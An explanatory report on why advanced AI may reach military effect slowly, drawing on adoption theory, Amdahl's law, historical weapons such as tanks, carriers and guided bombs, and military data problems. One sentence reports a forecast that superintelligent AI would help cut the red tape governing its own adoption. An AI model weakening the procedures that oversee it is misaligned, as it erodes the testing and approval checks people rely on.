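# Integration bottlenecks that may limit the military payoff of advanced AI

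## The claim that integration limits what AI adds to military power

An integration bottleneck is a step between a working artificial intelligence (AI) model and its effect in battle that limits how soon that effect comes or how large it is. Before armed forces can fight with a model, someone has to connect it to data, pay for it, test it, fit it onto hardware that works in the field and teach troops to use it. An enemy then tries to make it fail. Sceptics argue that these steps will delay, shrink or cap the advantage a country could gain even from superhuman AI, meaning AI that clearly exceeds the best people across most cognitive work, including planning and research. The argument matters to the case for racing to build such systems, because a lead of a few months in the laboratory is a large advantage if an army can use it at once but perhaps a very small one if the army needs ten years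 to do so.

### From a model to an effect in battle

The United States has some of the best AI models in the world and spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defence, yet there is still a wide gap between what a model can do and what the military can do with it. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) found that most AI in American service consists of narrow applications that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. By one official's account, staff using the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI-supported software for intelligence, targeting and planning, went from fewer than 100 targets a day to 5,000. American regional headquarters around the world now use such software, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Drones, however, still need a good deal of piloting. As an example of how slowly the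 military can change, Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, notes that the US Army began developing a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on one in June 2025.

Models usually go through much the same steps before they affect combat. A military chooses a task and finds usable data for it. Officials write a requirement (the formal statement of what the military needs), secure money and sign a contract. Testers check whether the system works and is safe under realistic conditions. Engineers then make it run at the tactical edge, where forward units, vehicles and drones have little power, computing or communication. Commanders rewrite doctrine (the agreed and taught way of fighting), train people in it and decide which actions need human approval. Coalition partners have to be able to share the system or at least its data. Finally, the system has to work against an opponent who jams, deceives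 and adapts.

Failure at a late step can waste the work done at all the earlier ones. A defence official told Steckler that during the US Navy's fighting with Yemen's Houthi movement in 2024, a warship captain put off installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. The software was ready to install, but it added nothing for that ship in that fight.

### Delay, ceiling and relative advantage

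To say that integration "limits" military AI can mean three different things, and the debate often runs them together.

The mildest version of the claim is that the full benefit of AI will arrive, but only after a fielding lag, the time between a capability existing in a laboratory and units being able to fight with it at scale. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) compares AI with electricity and suggests that its gestation in armed forces could last until around the 2050s. That date is less well supported than the general idea of a lag, because the paper was written before chatbots reached the general public, bases its timetable on one historical parallel, and allows that technologies may now spread faster than they used to.

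A ceiling means that the military never gets part of the benefit, however long it waits. Human approval is the most commonly proposed cause. Steckler expects some slowdown to persist as long as a human commander or operator is accountable for every use of force, and a better model does not remove that slowdown.

Relative advantage, the difference between two sides, is usually what matters in war. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, gives the machine gun as an example. It helped attackers when only one side had it. Once both sides had it, together with barbed wire, it was just as lethal but no longer gave an advantage, and it helped produce the stalemate of the First World War.

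Any one of these claims can hold without the others. If the United States and China both take ten years to field a capability, the delay is long but does not change the balance between them. If the United States takes two years and China takes five, the delay is short by military standards, but the United States still has the capability three years before China does. A ceiling that applies to both sides, for example because both require human approval of strikes, reduces the value of having the better model. A report of a late procurement programme is therefore evidence of delay in that programme, but it gives little reason to think the eventual effect will be small and no reason to think the rival is faster.

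### Horowitz: money and organisation as separate hurdles

Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory is the best-known explanation of why some militaries gain from an innovation and others do not. Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, set it out in his 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary, a state needs both the money to buy or build a technology and the internal capacity to change its recruiting, training or operations to suit it.

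The financial hurdle depends on the unit cost of the hardware and on whether the underlying technology is commercial or purely military. Commercial technologies spread faster because firms everywhere have reasons to copy them. The organisational hurdle depends on how much the innovation disrupts what a military sees as its central task, and on whose status it threatens. Aircraft carriers illustrate both hurdles. They are so expensive that only rich states buy them, but the Royal Navy's problem was organisational. It invented the carrier in 1918 but, as the world's best user of battleships, wanted it mainly as a base for planes that would spot for them. The American and Japanese navies were less committed to the battleship and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed.

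The two hurdles may differ greatly in size for AI. Training an advanced model takes a lot of computing hardware, but a finished algorithm is software, which is cheap to copy and much cheaper to run than to train. Horowitz points out that a remotely piloted Reaper drone and a fully autonomous one could look identical from the outside. The amount of organisational change required depends on how the AI is used. Software that sorts drone footage doesn't threaten senior officers' jobs, and Horowitz classes it as easy to adopt. The X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself, was harder to accept for a service built around pilots, and the US military declined to fund its production.

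Others have reached the same conclusion through different arguments. Daniels (2022), in *The AI "Revolution in Military Affairs"*, uses a framework associated with Andrew Marshall, who long headed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. In this framework, a military revolution needs new technology, new systems, new ways of operating and new organisations. Daniels found uneven progress with AI on technology and systems, and hardly any on operations and organisation. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, called the American gap in military AI institutional rather than technological.

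One reason for caution about the theory is that organisational capacity is hard to measure in advance. In an exchange on the scholarly forum H-Diplo, critics objected to Horowitz's use of terrorist groups' age as a measure of their flexibility when explaining the spread of suicide bombing. They thought size was a better measure. Horowitz concedes a related danger in arguments from military culture, since it can be difficult to tell whether an organisation is able to adopt something until it has tried. The theory could not forecast failures if low capacity were identified only after they happened.

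The other reason is that reorganising early can be a mistake, and a slow adopter is sometimes just waiting for better evidence. *The Case for Caution* (Plummer 2025) describes the "Pentomic" US Army of the 1950s, which replaced its traditional regiments with battle groups designed for a battlefield of tactical nuclear weapons. The change took nearly a decade and left the Army less ready for the missions it actually had.

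### Ding: diffusion over invention

Horowitz asks what an adopter must pay and change, while Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, asks which countries gain most from a technology. He argues that countries that spread it widely gain more than those that invent it, and he calls this spread through an economy or organisation diffusion. Ding (2024), in *The Innovation Fallacy*, bases this argument on industrial history. Between about 1870 and 1914 the United States did not make the world's most sophisticated machinery, but it used machine tools in almost every branch of industry. By 1907 it had more than twice as much machine horsepower per manufacturing worker as Britain or Germany. Ding attributes this more to a broad supply of ordinary engineers from land-grant schools and technical institutes than to a small elite of inventors.

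*The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024) argues that most assessments of national power give too much weight to novel advances and too little to the capacity to spread them, and it applies this argument to China. By one rough measure, it counts 159 universities suitable for training AI engineers in the United States and 29 in China. This count is some evidence about civilian talent, but weaker evidence about whether an infantry brigade will use AI software.

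Ding and Dafoe applied the argument to armed forces. They argue that a general-purpose technology such as electricity changes military power through many modest applications and through greater factory output, and that it favours militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology. They test this by comparing Britain with Russia before and during the First World War. Russia nearly kept pace in submarines, a narrow technology that required a narrow pool of skills. It fell far behind in electrical communications, and at the battle of Tannenberg in 1914 one of its two main armies had only twenty-five telephones. The submarine comparison is meant to rule out the rival explanation that Russia was poor at adopting any new technology. It does so reasonably well for this pair of countries, though Ding and Dafoe admit that relying on a single case limits how far the finding generalises.

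Ding and Dafoe disagree here with Horowitz, who describes two scenarios. In one, the important uses of AI come out of military research or need very expensive computing, and early adopters keep their lead. In the other, commercial AI spreads so easily that it narrows the gap between leading and lagging militaries. Ding and Dafoe reply to the second scenario with an analogy to electricity, saying that buying one dynamo did not electrify an army. Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as adoption. A Ukrainian company sells AI guidance modules for drones at $300 each, and a poor military can copy something like that, but rebuilding logistics, planning and intelligence around AI takes thousands of people who understand the technology.

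### Eight barriers, and the view that they will fall

Steckler builds on both men and sorts the obstacles into eight overlapping kinds. Technical problems are the research and engineering still needed to make a system feasible at scale. Cultural inertia is resistance from people and teams in the military, and bureaucratic processes are the procedures they must follow to change anything. Political obstacles come from legislators, companies, campaigners and voters. Industrial challenges concern factories, labour, components and funding. Testing and evaluation requirements cover proof of safety, performance and reliability. He uses "integration complexities" narrowly, to mean the difficulty units have in fielding a system, training with it and trusting it. Oversight constraints are the human decisions that slow a mission once the system is in service. He derived the list from autonomous drones,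 so it gives manufacturing more weight than a list for planning software would. He thinks some of the barriers, including testing and oversight, are worth modernising and keeping.

The opposing view is that sufficiently capable AI makes integration easy. Its clearest statement is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes are costly, and note that institutions making consequential predictions about people still mostly use decades-old statistical methods. The AI Futures Project replies that they are looking at the most cautious adopters, although the boldest set the pace. It argues that older software had to be bought, installed and taught, whereas a general, humanlike model fits into existing work much as a new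 assistant would. The group says this is why 76% of doctors in one study it cites were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, largely without waiting for their hospitals. It names the military as one of three adopters that matter most, and expects superintelligent AI to help cut the red tape that slows its own adoption. It grants that robots and factories present more barriers. Its examples don't show whether habits that spread from person to person can also spread through an organisation that controls who may connect what to a weapon.

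### The arithmetic of a chain

A formula from computing makes the dispute more exact. In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. If AI accelerates a share *s* of the total time by a factor *k*, and everything else stays the same, then

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

If AI makes 60 days' worth of work in a 100-day process ten times faster, that work takes 6 days and the other 40 days are unchanged. The whole process then takes 46 days, which is about 2.2 times faster. Infinitely fast AI would cut it to 40 days, or 2.5 times faster, saving 6 more days. Shortening the 40 days of work that AI doesn't speed up by 15% would also save 6 days.

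*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI-assisted work in general, treating the work that needs fresh human judgment as the part that does not shrink. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives a harsher case from hardware design, where a twentyfold speedup of work that takes a fifth of the time makes the whole process only 1.235 times faster. A few values show how much the result depends on *s*.

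| Share of time AI accelerates (*s*) | Whole process if that share runs 10 times faster | Whole process if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 times faster | 1.25 times faster |
| 60% | 2.2 times faster | 2.5 times faster |
| 90% | 5.3 times faster | 10 times faster |
| 99% | 9.2 times faster | 100 times faster |

Sceptics in effect hold that *s*, the share of a process that AI speeds up, will remain modest for most military processes. The AI Futures Project expects it to approach 100%, because AI would come to do the paperwork, the testing and the persuading as well. Ding's point also fits the formula. Suppose a rival's weaker model makes work only three times faster, but the rival has reorganised so that the model speeds up 80 of the 100 days of work. Its process takes about 47 days, against 46 for the side with the tenfold model and the older organisation.

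These figures are illustrative, and 60% is not a measurement of any real army. The formula assumes a fixed set of steps done one after another, but a military can run some of them at the same time. If 20 of the 40 slow days are testing and 20 are training, and the two can overlap completely, the total drops from 46 days to 26 with no improvement in the AI. A commander may also skip a step and accept the risk, while new steps, such as checking the machine's output, can add time. The formula also measures only time. John Gustafson, another computer scientist, argued in 1988 that people with faster machines tend to take on bigger jobs instead of finishing the old ones sooner. A headquarters might spend the same week examining ten times as many targets or making a better plan.

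Redesign is the largest omission. Ding and Dafoe note that factory owners saved little energy when they merely swapped a steam engine for an electric motor. The main gains came once owners had given each machine its own motor and rebuilt the factory's whole power system around that change. An estimate of electricity's value based on the old layout would have been far too low, though there would have been time to correct it, because electrification took off in American industry some four decades after the dynamo.

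## How long earlier military technologies took to pay off

Armed forces have taken almost as long to benefit from some weapons as American factories took to benefit from electric power. The table gives rough dates for five technologies that took decades to pay off and two that did not. "Decisive use" means the first campaign in which the technology did much to determine the outcome. Historians disagree about several of the dates.

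| Technology | Working version | First combat use | Decisive use at scale | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 1915 | 1916 | 1940 | Early engineering trouble, then organisation and doctrine |
| Aircraft carrier | 1918 | 1918 | 1941–42 | Weak aircraft, organisation, doctrine |
| Precision-guided munitions | Early 1940s | 1943 | 1991 | Engineering until the late 1960s, then mostly organisation |
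| Armed drones | 1971 | 2001 | 2020 | Engineering, money, organisation |
| Tactical data links | About 1960 | 1960s | 2001–03 | Money, and agreeing standards across services |
| Radar air defence | 1935 | 1939 | 1940 | Engineering, with new procedures developed alongside |
| Atomic bomb | 1945 | 1945 | 1945 | Engineering and money |

The dates for drones and data links are the least precise. An American drone fired a missile in a test in 1971, and a Predator drone fired one in combat in Afghanistan thirty years later. The closest to a decisive case is the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. War on the Rocks describes how Azerbaijan combined drones with other sensors and weapons to break up Armenian air defences and wear down ground forces. Data links pass radar tracks and orders between ships, aircraft and headquarters without anyone having to speak. Koudelka, in *Network-Enabled Precision Guided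 Munitions*, credits networked weapons and sensors with helping American forces in Afghanistan and Iraq, but they did not decide any single battle.

### Tanks and carriers between the wars

The British first used tanks in battle on the Somme in September 1916. At Cambrai in November 1917, they massed them to try to break through the German lines. The tanks were slow and often broke down. One British officer planned to send tanks against German headquarters in 1919, but the war ended first, and two decades of peace in Europe followed.

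Ideas about tanks crossed borders easily. Heinz Guderian, a leading developer of German armoured operations, sought out the latest British writing on the subject and met resistance from his own army, according to The Strategy Bridge's *Interwar Airpower, Grand Strategy, and Military Innovation*. When Germany attacked in the west in May 1940, it had 3,227 tanks against the Allies' 4,098, according to the defence analyst Barry Watts in *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* (2007). Watts thinks the French Char B was possibly the best tank on any battlefield that year. But Germany had ten armoured divisions to the Allies' four. The German divisions combined tanks with infantry, artillery and engineers who could keep up with them, while the French spread many of their tanks among the infantry.

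Germany still came close to failing. Three of the six initial attempts to cross the River Meuse failed, and Guderian called his own success at Sedan "almost a miracle". Germany also had nearly twice as many aircraft. The campaign is good evidence that owning tanks was not enough, but weaker evidence that the German method was bound to win.

Reorganising around the tank could also make an army worse. Britain built armoured brigades that consisted almost entirely of tanks and expected them to fight with little help from infantry or artillery. The brigades did badly in North Africa in 1941 and 1942. According to War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, the political scientist Kendrick Kuo uses this case to argue that innovation can damage military effectiveness.

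The Royal Navy made less of the carrier than its rivals did, partly because it was attached to the battleship and partly because the Royal Air Force controlled its carrier aircraft for most of the period between the wars. The US Navy was lucky in the Washington naval treaty of 1922, which stopped it from completing its new battlecruisers but let it turn two of the hulls into large carriers. Wargames at the Naval War College suggested that aircraft did most damage when they struck in large groups. Joseph Reeves, who took command of the fleet's aircraft in 1925, then drilled the crew of the small experimental carrier *Langley* until it could operate about 40 planes instead of a dozen or so. In a 1929 exercise, the *Saratoga*, one of the converted battlecruisers, launched a mock raid on the Panama Canal.

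At first the aircraft weren't good enough for these ideas to work, because the biplanes of the 1920s carried too little to threaten battleships reliably. Japan put six carriers into one striking force in 1941 and used it against Pearl Harbor. The Americans sank four of the six at Midway the following June. Daniels notes that both navies had advanced carriers and aircraft, and attributes the American advantage to better ways of organising and using them. This seems slightly unfair to Japan, which massed its carriers first. American codebreaking and shipbuilding also mattered.

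The National Interest's *Cavalry to Computer* points out that it took the Second World War to convince most armies, including much of the German army, of what armoured warfare could do. The war also convinced the American and Japanese navies that the carrier would be the centre of the fleet. Part of each gap of twenty-odd years was therefore spent waiting for a big enough war, so the gap overstates how long these forces took to become ready.

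### A weapon that worked and still waited

Laser-guided bombs are harder to explain this way, because they succeeded in one war but the US Air Force fully embraced them only after another. The first laser worked in 1960. The Air Force signed contracts for prototype bombs in late 1965, and crews began dropping them in Vietnam in May 1968. More than half of the first 76 hit their targets directly, whereas half of the ordinary bombs dropped on heavily defended targets landed more than 500 feet away. By 1968, the United States had flown some 870 sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam and lost eleven planes without bringing down a span. On 13 May 1972, fourteen aircraft with 24 laser-guided bombs and some unguided ones knocked one end of the bridge off its support.

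Even so, the Air Force did not make guided weapons the backbone of its bombing plans until after the 1991 Gulf War, and naval aviators held back for another decade. Some reasons were technical. The bombs needed clear air, which Europe often lacked, and in 1972 the Air Force had only six of the laser pods that crews needed over the most heavily defended areas. Other reasons involved money and status. Air Force leaders preferred buying aircraft to munitions, and many believed that the F-16's bombing computer made ordinary bombs accurate enough. It did on practice ranges, but not from the heights pilots flew at over Iraq. Squadrons also most respected the pilot who was best at manual dive-bombing, a skill that laser guidance made less valuable.

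Watts gives this culture a lot of weight, though he grants that the worry about weather had some basis. In the late 1980s, the Air Force and Navy successfully tested guidance kits that did not need clear air, then ignored them until after the Gulf War, which supports his view.

Other parts of the American military adopted guided weapons at different speeds. Submarine crews began turning to guided torpedoes before the Second World War ended, because an unguided torpedo had little chance of hitting a submerged submarine that could turn, dive and climb. Tank crews were still relying on guns when Watts wrote in 2007, and he thinks they were right, since a shell crosses two or three kilometres before an enemy tank can get out of the way. The speed of adoption depended a great deal on whether the old method still worked. But eagerness to adopt guided weapons did not guarantee that they would perform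 well. The first Soviet nuclear submarines could outrun the American Mark-37 torpedo, and its faster replacement did not enter service until the early 1970s.

### Fast cases

The atomic bomb took about three years from the start of the Manhattan Project in 1942 to its use in August 1945. The hard parts were physics, engineering and money, and the United States created a separate organisation to deal with them. One specially trained group delivered the bomb in modified B-29 bombers, so the rest of the armed forces barely had to change. Within a few years the bomb was central to American strategy. Brookings' *Beware the RMAnia* distinguishes revolutions in warfare that came from a single technology, such as nuclear weapons, from those that came from linking several technologies, such as German armoured warfare and carrier airpower. Nuclear forces did need a lot of reorganisation later, when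 governments added missiles, submarines and elaborate control systems.

Radar is a less clear-cut example. British scientists showed in February 1935 that radio waves could detect an aircraft, and by the summer of 1940 a chain of radar stations was helping the Royal Air Force direct its fighters towards German raids. Watts calls this the first recognisably modern battle network. It needed new plotting rooms, new reporting procedures and controllers who told pilots where to fly. That was a lot of reorganisation for five years, but Fighter Command ran most of the system, the threat was specific, and the air force began practising interceptions in 1936, before most of the stations existed.

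The proximity fuze and the Copperhead artillery shell offer a closer comparison. The fuze used a tiny radio set to detonate a shell when it came near its target. American work on it began in 1940, and ships were using it in combat by January 1943. Gunners loaded and fired much as before. Copperhead, a laser-guided shell for destroying tanks, first flew in 1972 and entered service in 1982. An observer had to hold a laser on the target for the last 13 seconds of flight while staying in touch with the gun crew. The laser and the shell also had to be on matching settings. The US Army had planned to buy 133,058 rounds but bought 24,845. The burden on Copperhead's users explains only part of the difference, because the fuze had the advantage of wartime urgency and Copperhead also suffered from engineering problems and rising costs.

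### What the factories had to change

The economist Paul David's work on electrification helps explain these delays. It shows what held back the redesign of factories, which Ding and Dafoe note brought most of the gains. Electric motors were driving some factory machinery by about 1883, but in 1900 they supplied less than 5% of mechanical drive in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) found that American manufacturing output, relative to the labour and capital that went into it, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

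Electricity was expensive until large regional power stations brought the price down, and owners with working steam or water-powered plants had little reason to scrap them. Many just used electric motors to turn the heavy overhead shafts that drove whole groups of machines. Giving each machine its own motor let owners remove the shafts, build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order of the work, and change one department without stopping the rest. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929, and productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups.

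David and Wright credit other factors besides electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, industrial wages relative to other prices were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier, and employers were trying to keep more reliable workers for longer. A good climate for investment also let firms build new plants instead of patching old ones.

Armed forces, like factories, have existing plant that still works, including ships, aircraft and headquarters. In *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare*, Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo (2023) worry that the US military will add AI to its existing staffs, as some interwar armies added tanks to infantry units. They cite General Gordon Sullivan's attempt to digitise the US Army in the 1990s, which took another generation to produce the change he wanted. Judging whether a reorganisation worked is probably harder for an army than for a factory owner. The owner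 could see costs fall, but an army that reorganises in peacetime may not find out for years whether it chose well.

### How far the cases support a forecast

People choose historical cases after they know the outcomes. *Analyses of Speed and Adoption of RMA in Post Cold War Environment* (2010), a study released by the Pentagon, acknowledges that analysts disagree about which military revolutions have occurred. Failures tend to be left out. The US Army put a gun-launched missile called Shillelagh into service on tanks and later abandoned it, and nobody lists it as a revolution with a long delay. The usual cases therefore show how long successful technologies took to pay off, but not how often technologies succeeded. Easy successes such as the proximity fuze also get less attention, which makes military innovation look slower than it is.

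The starting date can matter as much as the choice of case. Guided munitions took 48 years, counting from their first combat use in 1943 to the Gulf War, but laser-guided bombs took 23 years from their first use. The US Navy flew explosive-carrying drones against Japanese targets in 1944, and counting from then would lengthen the wait for armed drones from 19 years to 76.

A more serious objection is that AI often arrives as software for machines that armed forces already own. Kreps (2025) argues in *AI on the Frontline* that AI has moved from research to combat at unprecedented speed. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that first used AI to find objects in drone video, went from training its algorithms to live use in under a year. Ukrainian developers have updated their Delta battlefield system within days. Kreps contrasts this pace with that of early laser-guided bombs, which spent years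 in limited roles.

The laser bomb doesn't fit that contrast very well. It was a fairly cheap kit for an existing bomb and reached combat about two and a half years after the prototype contracts, but the long wait came afterwards. Kreps herself warns that AI is now outpacing doctrine and training. Quick first use is therefore weak evidence that decisive use will follow quickly. Unlike a bomb kit, software can be corrected and sent out again almost at once, but that should shorten the engineering part of the delay more than the organisational part.

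Earlier forecasters made mistakes in both directions. CSBA's *Precision Strike* reports that many observers in the early 1990s expected precision strike to spread rapidly around the world. It did not, partly because munitions, sensors, navigation and communications were so hard to combine, according to The National Interest's *Precision Strike*. Michael O'Hanlon reviewed his own forecast from 2000 in Brookings' *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (2018). He had expected much better computers but had not adequately foreseen the vulnerabilities that came with them.

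### Choosing a reference class

"Military AI" is too broad to have a useful reference class, meaning a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable to the new one. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* likens AI to the internal combustion engine, which went into lorries, tanks and bombers. Armies took longer to learn to use some of these than others. It makes more sense to take one use of AI at a time and ask how much reorganisation it needs. The cases above then suggest these rough ranges.

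| What the use requires | Comparable cases | Years from a working version to a large effect |
|---|---|---|
| The same people do much the same job | Proximity fuze, atomic bomb | Up to 5 |
| One service changes its procedures, skills or sources of status | Radar air defence, laser-guided bombs | 5 to 25 |
| New formations, or equipment linked across services | Tanks, carriers, data links | About 25 to 45 |

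These estimates are starting points, not measured probabilities, because there are so few cases. The boundaries are also unclear. Laser-guided bombs took about as long to pay off as tanks did, even though they needed much less reorganisation.

Project Maven's software was in live use by the end of 2017. Counting from then, a forecaster would have expected software that helps analysts search drone video to have a large effect by about 2022. The expected date for a large effect would fall between 2022 and 2042 if an air force has to rebuild its targeting procedures around such software, and between roughly 2042 and 2062 for a network that joins the sensors and weapons of every service. For a use that first worked in 2026, the count would start in that year. The forecaster would move towards the early end of a range if a war were under way or one commander controlled the whole task, and would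 leave some probability that the use turns out like Copperhead.

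## Choosing tasks and getting usable data

How soon a use of AI benefits a military depends partly on which task the military picks and whether it has usable data for that task. The best-known guide to choosing tasks is *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), by Avi Goldfarb, who studies the economics of AI, and the political scientist Jon Lindsay. They argue that machine learning makes prediction easier, which raises the value of good data and of human judgment about goals. Both tend to be scarce in war.

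### Cheap prediction, scarce data and judgment

Prediction here means using available information to fill in missing information. Examples include translating a sentence and recognising a tank in a photograph, where the software infers a label from the pixels. Goldfarb and Lindsay treat prediction as one of four parts of a decision, along with data, judgment and action.

Suppose a warship's crew sees an aircraft approaching. The radar supplies the data, and software predicts whether the aircraft is hostile. Judgment means deciding how much worse one mistake would be than the other. If the captain thinks that shooting down an airliner would be nine times as bad as letting an attacker through, the ship should fire only when the chance that the aircraft is hostile exceeds 90%. A better model estimates that chance more accurately, but the captain or a superior still has to decide how much worse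 it would be to shoot down an airliner.

Data and judgment are complements of prediction, so they become more valuable as prediction becomes easier, just as cheaper bread increases demand for butter. A headquarters that receives thousands of predictions a day needs more data to base them on and more people who can decide what to do about them.

Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, explains why businesses find these complements easier to get. Firms work under laws and shared technical standards and repeat similar transactions often enough to learn from them, while wars are rare and have few agreed rules. An older Brookings commentary, *Why the AI revolution hasn’t swept the military*, adds that internet users label their own photographs with captions and hashtags for free, while armed forces have to pay people to collect and label data that an enemy is trying to hide or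 corrupt.

### Where to begin

Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by the quality of the data and the clarity of the judgment. The table lists one task for each of their four categories.

| | Plentiful, reliable data | Sparse or unreliable data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Ordering spare parts: automate | Recognising targets in an unfamiliar region: automation is risky |
| **Difficult or changing goals** | Intelligence analysis: people and machines work together | Campaign strategy: people have the advantage |

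Ordering spare parts is suited to automation because staff can write the rule in advance (if stock falls below ten, order twenty) and there are years of past orders to learn from. Lindsay's general test is that full automation may be feasible if a decision has the form "if X then Y" and there is plenty of data for distinguishing X from everything else. Intelligence analysts also have plenty of data, but what they are looking for changes with the mission, so they have to guide the software and check its results. In target recognition, the instruction may be clear, but a machine with too little data will carry it out against the wrong people. Campaign strategy has few comparable past cases, and political leaders may disagree about what they want.

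A military adopting AI would therefore start with supply and administration, then give analysts better tools. For target recognition, it would spend money on data before giving the system more autonomy, and it would leave strategy until last. This order reflects where AI is likely to work, which may not be where it would do most to win a war. An army that follows it could save money on administration for several years before gaining much advantage in combat.

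A task can become more suitable for automation as data accumulates. Years of drone warfare have given Ukraine a great deal of footage of Russian armour, so recognising a Russian tank there is now a much better candidate for automation than recognising a camouflaged launcher on a Pacific island.

Supply and maintenance can be harder than the table suggests. In *Dirty Data* (2026), Callahan, Canchola and colleagues, a group of US Army data specialists, examined 196,516 observations from the records of 4,097 bulldozers and found more than 82% of them useless. About 62% of the bulldozers had obvious anomalies, such as odometer readings that went down. In a typical month of labour records, over half the entries gave a time of 0.1 or 0.2 hours, and most were under an hour even for jobs that should take several. A few very large entries offset the many tiny ones, so the totals that commanders saw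 looked reasonable.

Callahan and colleagues blame bad data on incentives more than carelessness. Accurate entries take time and bring the soldier little benefit, while units are under pressure to show that they have reported. They contrast this with an experimental app for tracking the training of aircraft mechanics, which replaced paper forms, filled in routine fields automatically and let mechanics see their own progress. The app's developers have since used its data to build a model that predicts how capable a mechanic is. Callahan and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the model, but they make a good case that the Army could fix some bad data without better AI by making the records useful to the people who enter them.

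### Collecting and labelling

The US Navy has the opposite problem to the one with the bulldozer records, because its sensors produce far more data than it can keep. Lieutenant Artem Sherbinin, then chief technology officer of the Navy task force that brings AI to surface ships, estimated that each warship produces about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day (Inside Defense, 2024). He said the Navy was capturing "miniscule percentages" of it because ships lacked storage and it was hard to persuade the Pentagon to pay for more. When ships began intercepting Houthi missiles in October 2023, getting the sensor data off them took weeks or even months. By mid-2024 the Navy was aiming to cut that to 24 hours.

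A more permanent fix is at an early stage. In March 2026, the Navy received its first kit for continuously collecting data on ships and preparing it for AI, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy program turns ships into continuous data pipelines for AI development* (2026).

The small share captured may be less of a problem than it sounds, since much of what a ship's sensors record is presumably empty sea and sky. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, also selects from its data. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used about 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. They took 30-second stretches from nearly 6 million drives and filtered them for validity, interest and variety. A navy likewise needs the few minutes in which a missile approaches more than it needs the rest of the day. But it can use those minutes only if it stored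 them, and it records missile attacks far less often than Waymo records busy junctions.

Baniodeh and colleagues also found that their models kept improving as computing power and data grew. For the same amount of computing power, the best driving model was about one-fiftieth the size of the best language model. They suspect this is partly because driving models need more examples to learn uncommon situations. If so, a shortage of data would be a particular problem in combat. Steckler points out that Waymo collects data where its cars will operate, but militaries have no similar data for the unfamiliar places where they might have to fight. High-flying aircraft can navigate by comparing camera images with satellite pictures, but small drones near the ground have no equivalent reference. Crewless ships are still worse than people at spotting whales, also because of a lack of training data.

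Ukraine comes closest to having a military counterpart to Waymo's data. The Japan Times (2024) reported that OCHI, a nonprofit system that gathers video from more than 15,000 Ukrainian drone crews, had collected 2 million hours of it since 2022. That is about four times as many hours as Waymo used. But Waymo's data includes the tracked positions of nearby vehicles and pedestrians, while raw video is of limited use for training a target detector until someone labels what it shows.

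The US Army has struggled with this kind of labelling. In Breaking Defense's *‘Plug and play’* (2024), Colonel Chris Anderson, the manager of Project Linchpin, the Army's programme for delivering AI to its forces, described the Army's data as "in pretty tough shape". It was unlabelled and "spread out all over the place", and the labels that did exist sometimes made sense only to the people who wrote them. In an early pilot, a unit in the Middle East command wanted to find a specific target and supplied data it had already labelled. The labels were poor, so Linchpin and a contractor put a lot of time and effort into redoing them. The finished model then didn't work properly on the unit's computers, which used a different type of chip.

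### Joining data and getting permission to use it

Well-labelled data may still sit in systems that cannot exchange it. The Maven Smart System drew on 179 sources at the Middle East command in 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Many sensors used their own data formats, and before Maven, analysts sometimes worked from printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in March 2026 that people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

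Cukor's figure is a recollection by someone who built the remedy, so it is weaker evidence than a measurement. If it is even roughly right, Amdahl's formula shows why joining data matters so much. A perfect AI analyst that instantly did the 3% spent on analysis would make the whole job only 1.03 times faster. Software that assembled the data ten times faster, with no improvement in analysis, would make it 7.9 times faster.

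Secrecy keeps some data separate. In 2026, Robert Shaffer, deputy director of intelligence at US Space Command, called AI adoption "the toughest challenge for us". In GovCIO Media's *Military Leaders Say AI Needs Better Data to Reach the Battlefield*, he said this meant working out how to use AI properly, in the right enclave (a walled-off part of a network with its own security rules) and with access to the material it needs. A model outside an enclave can't use the secret images or reports inside it.

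Putting a model on a classified network also takes work. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to do this, through a partnership with Palantir announced in November 2024. CSIS quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying in 2026 that he could not simply turn on a few other companies' models, because integrating with these protected systems takes so much work.

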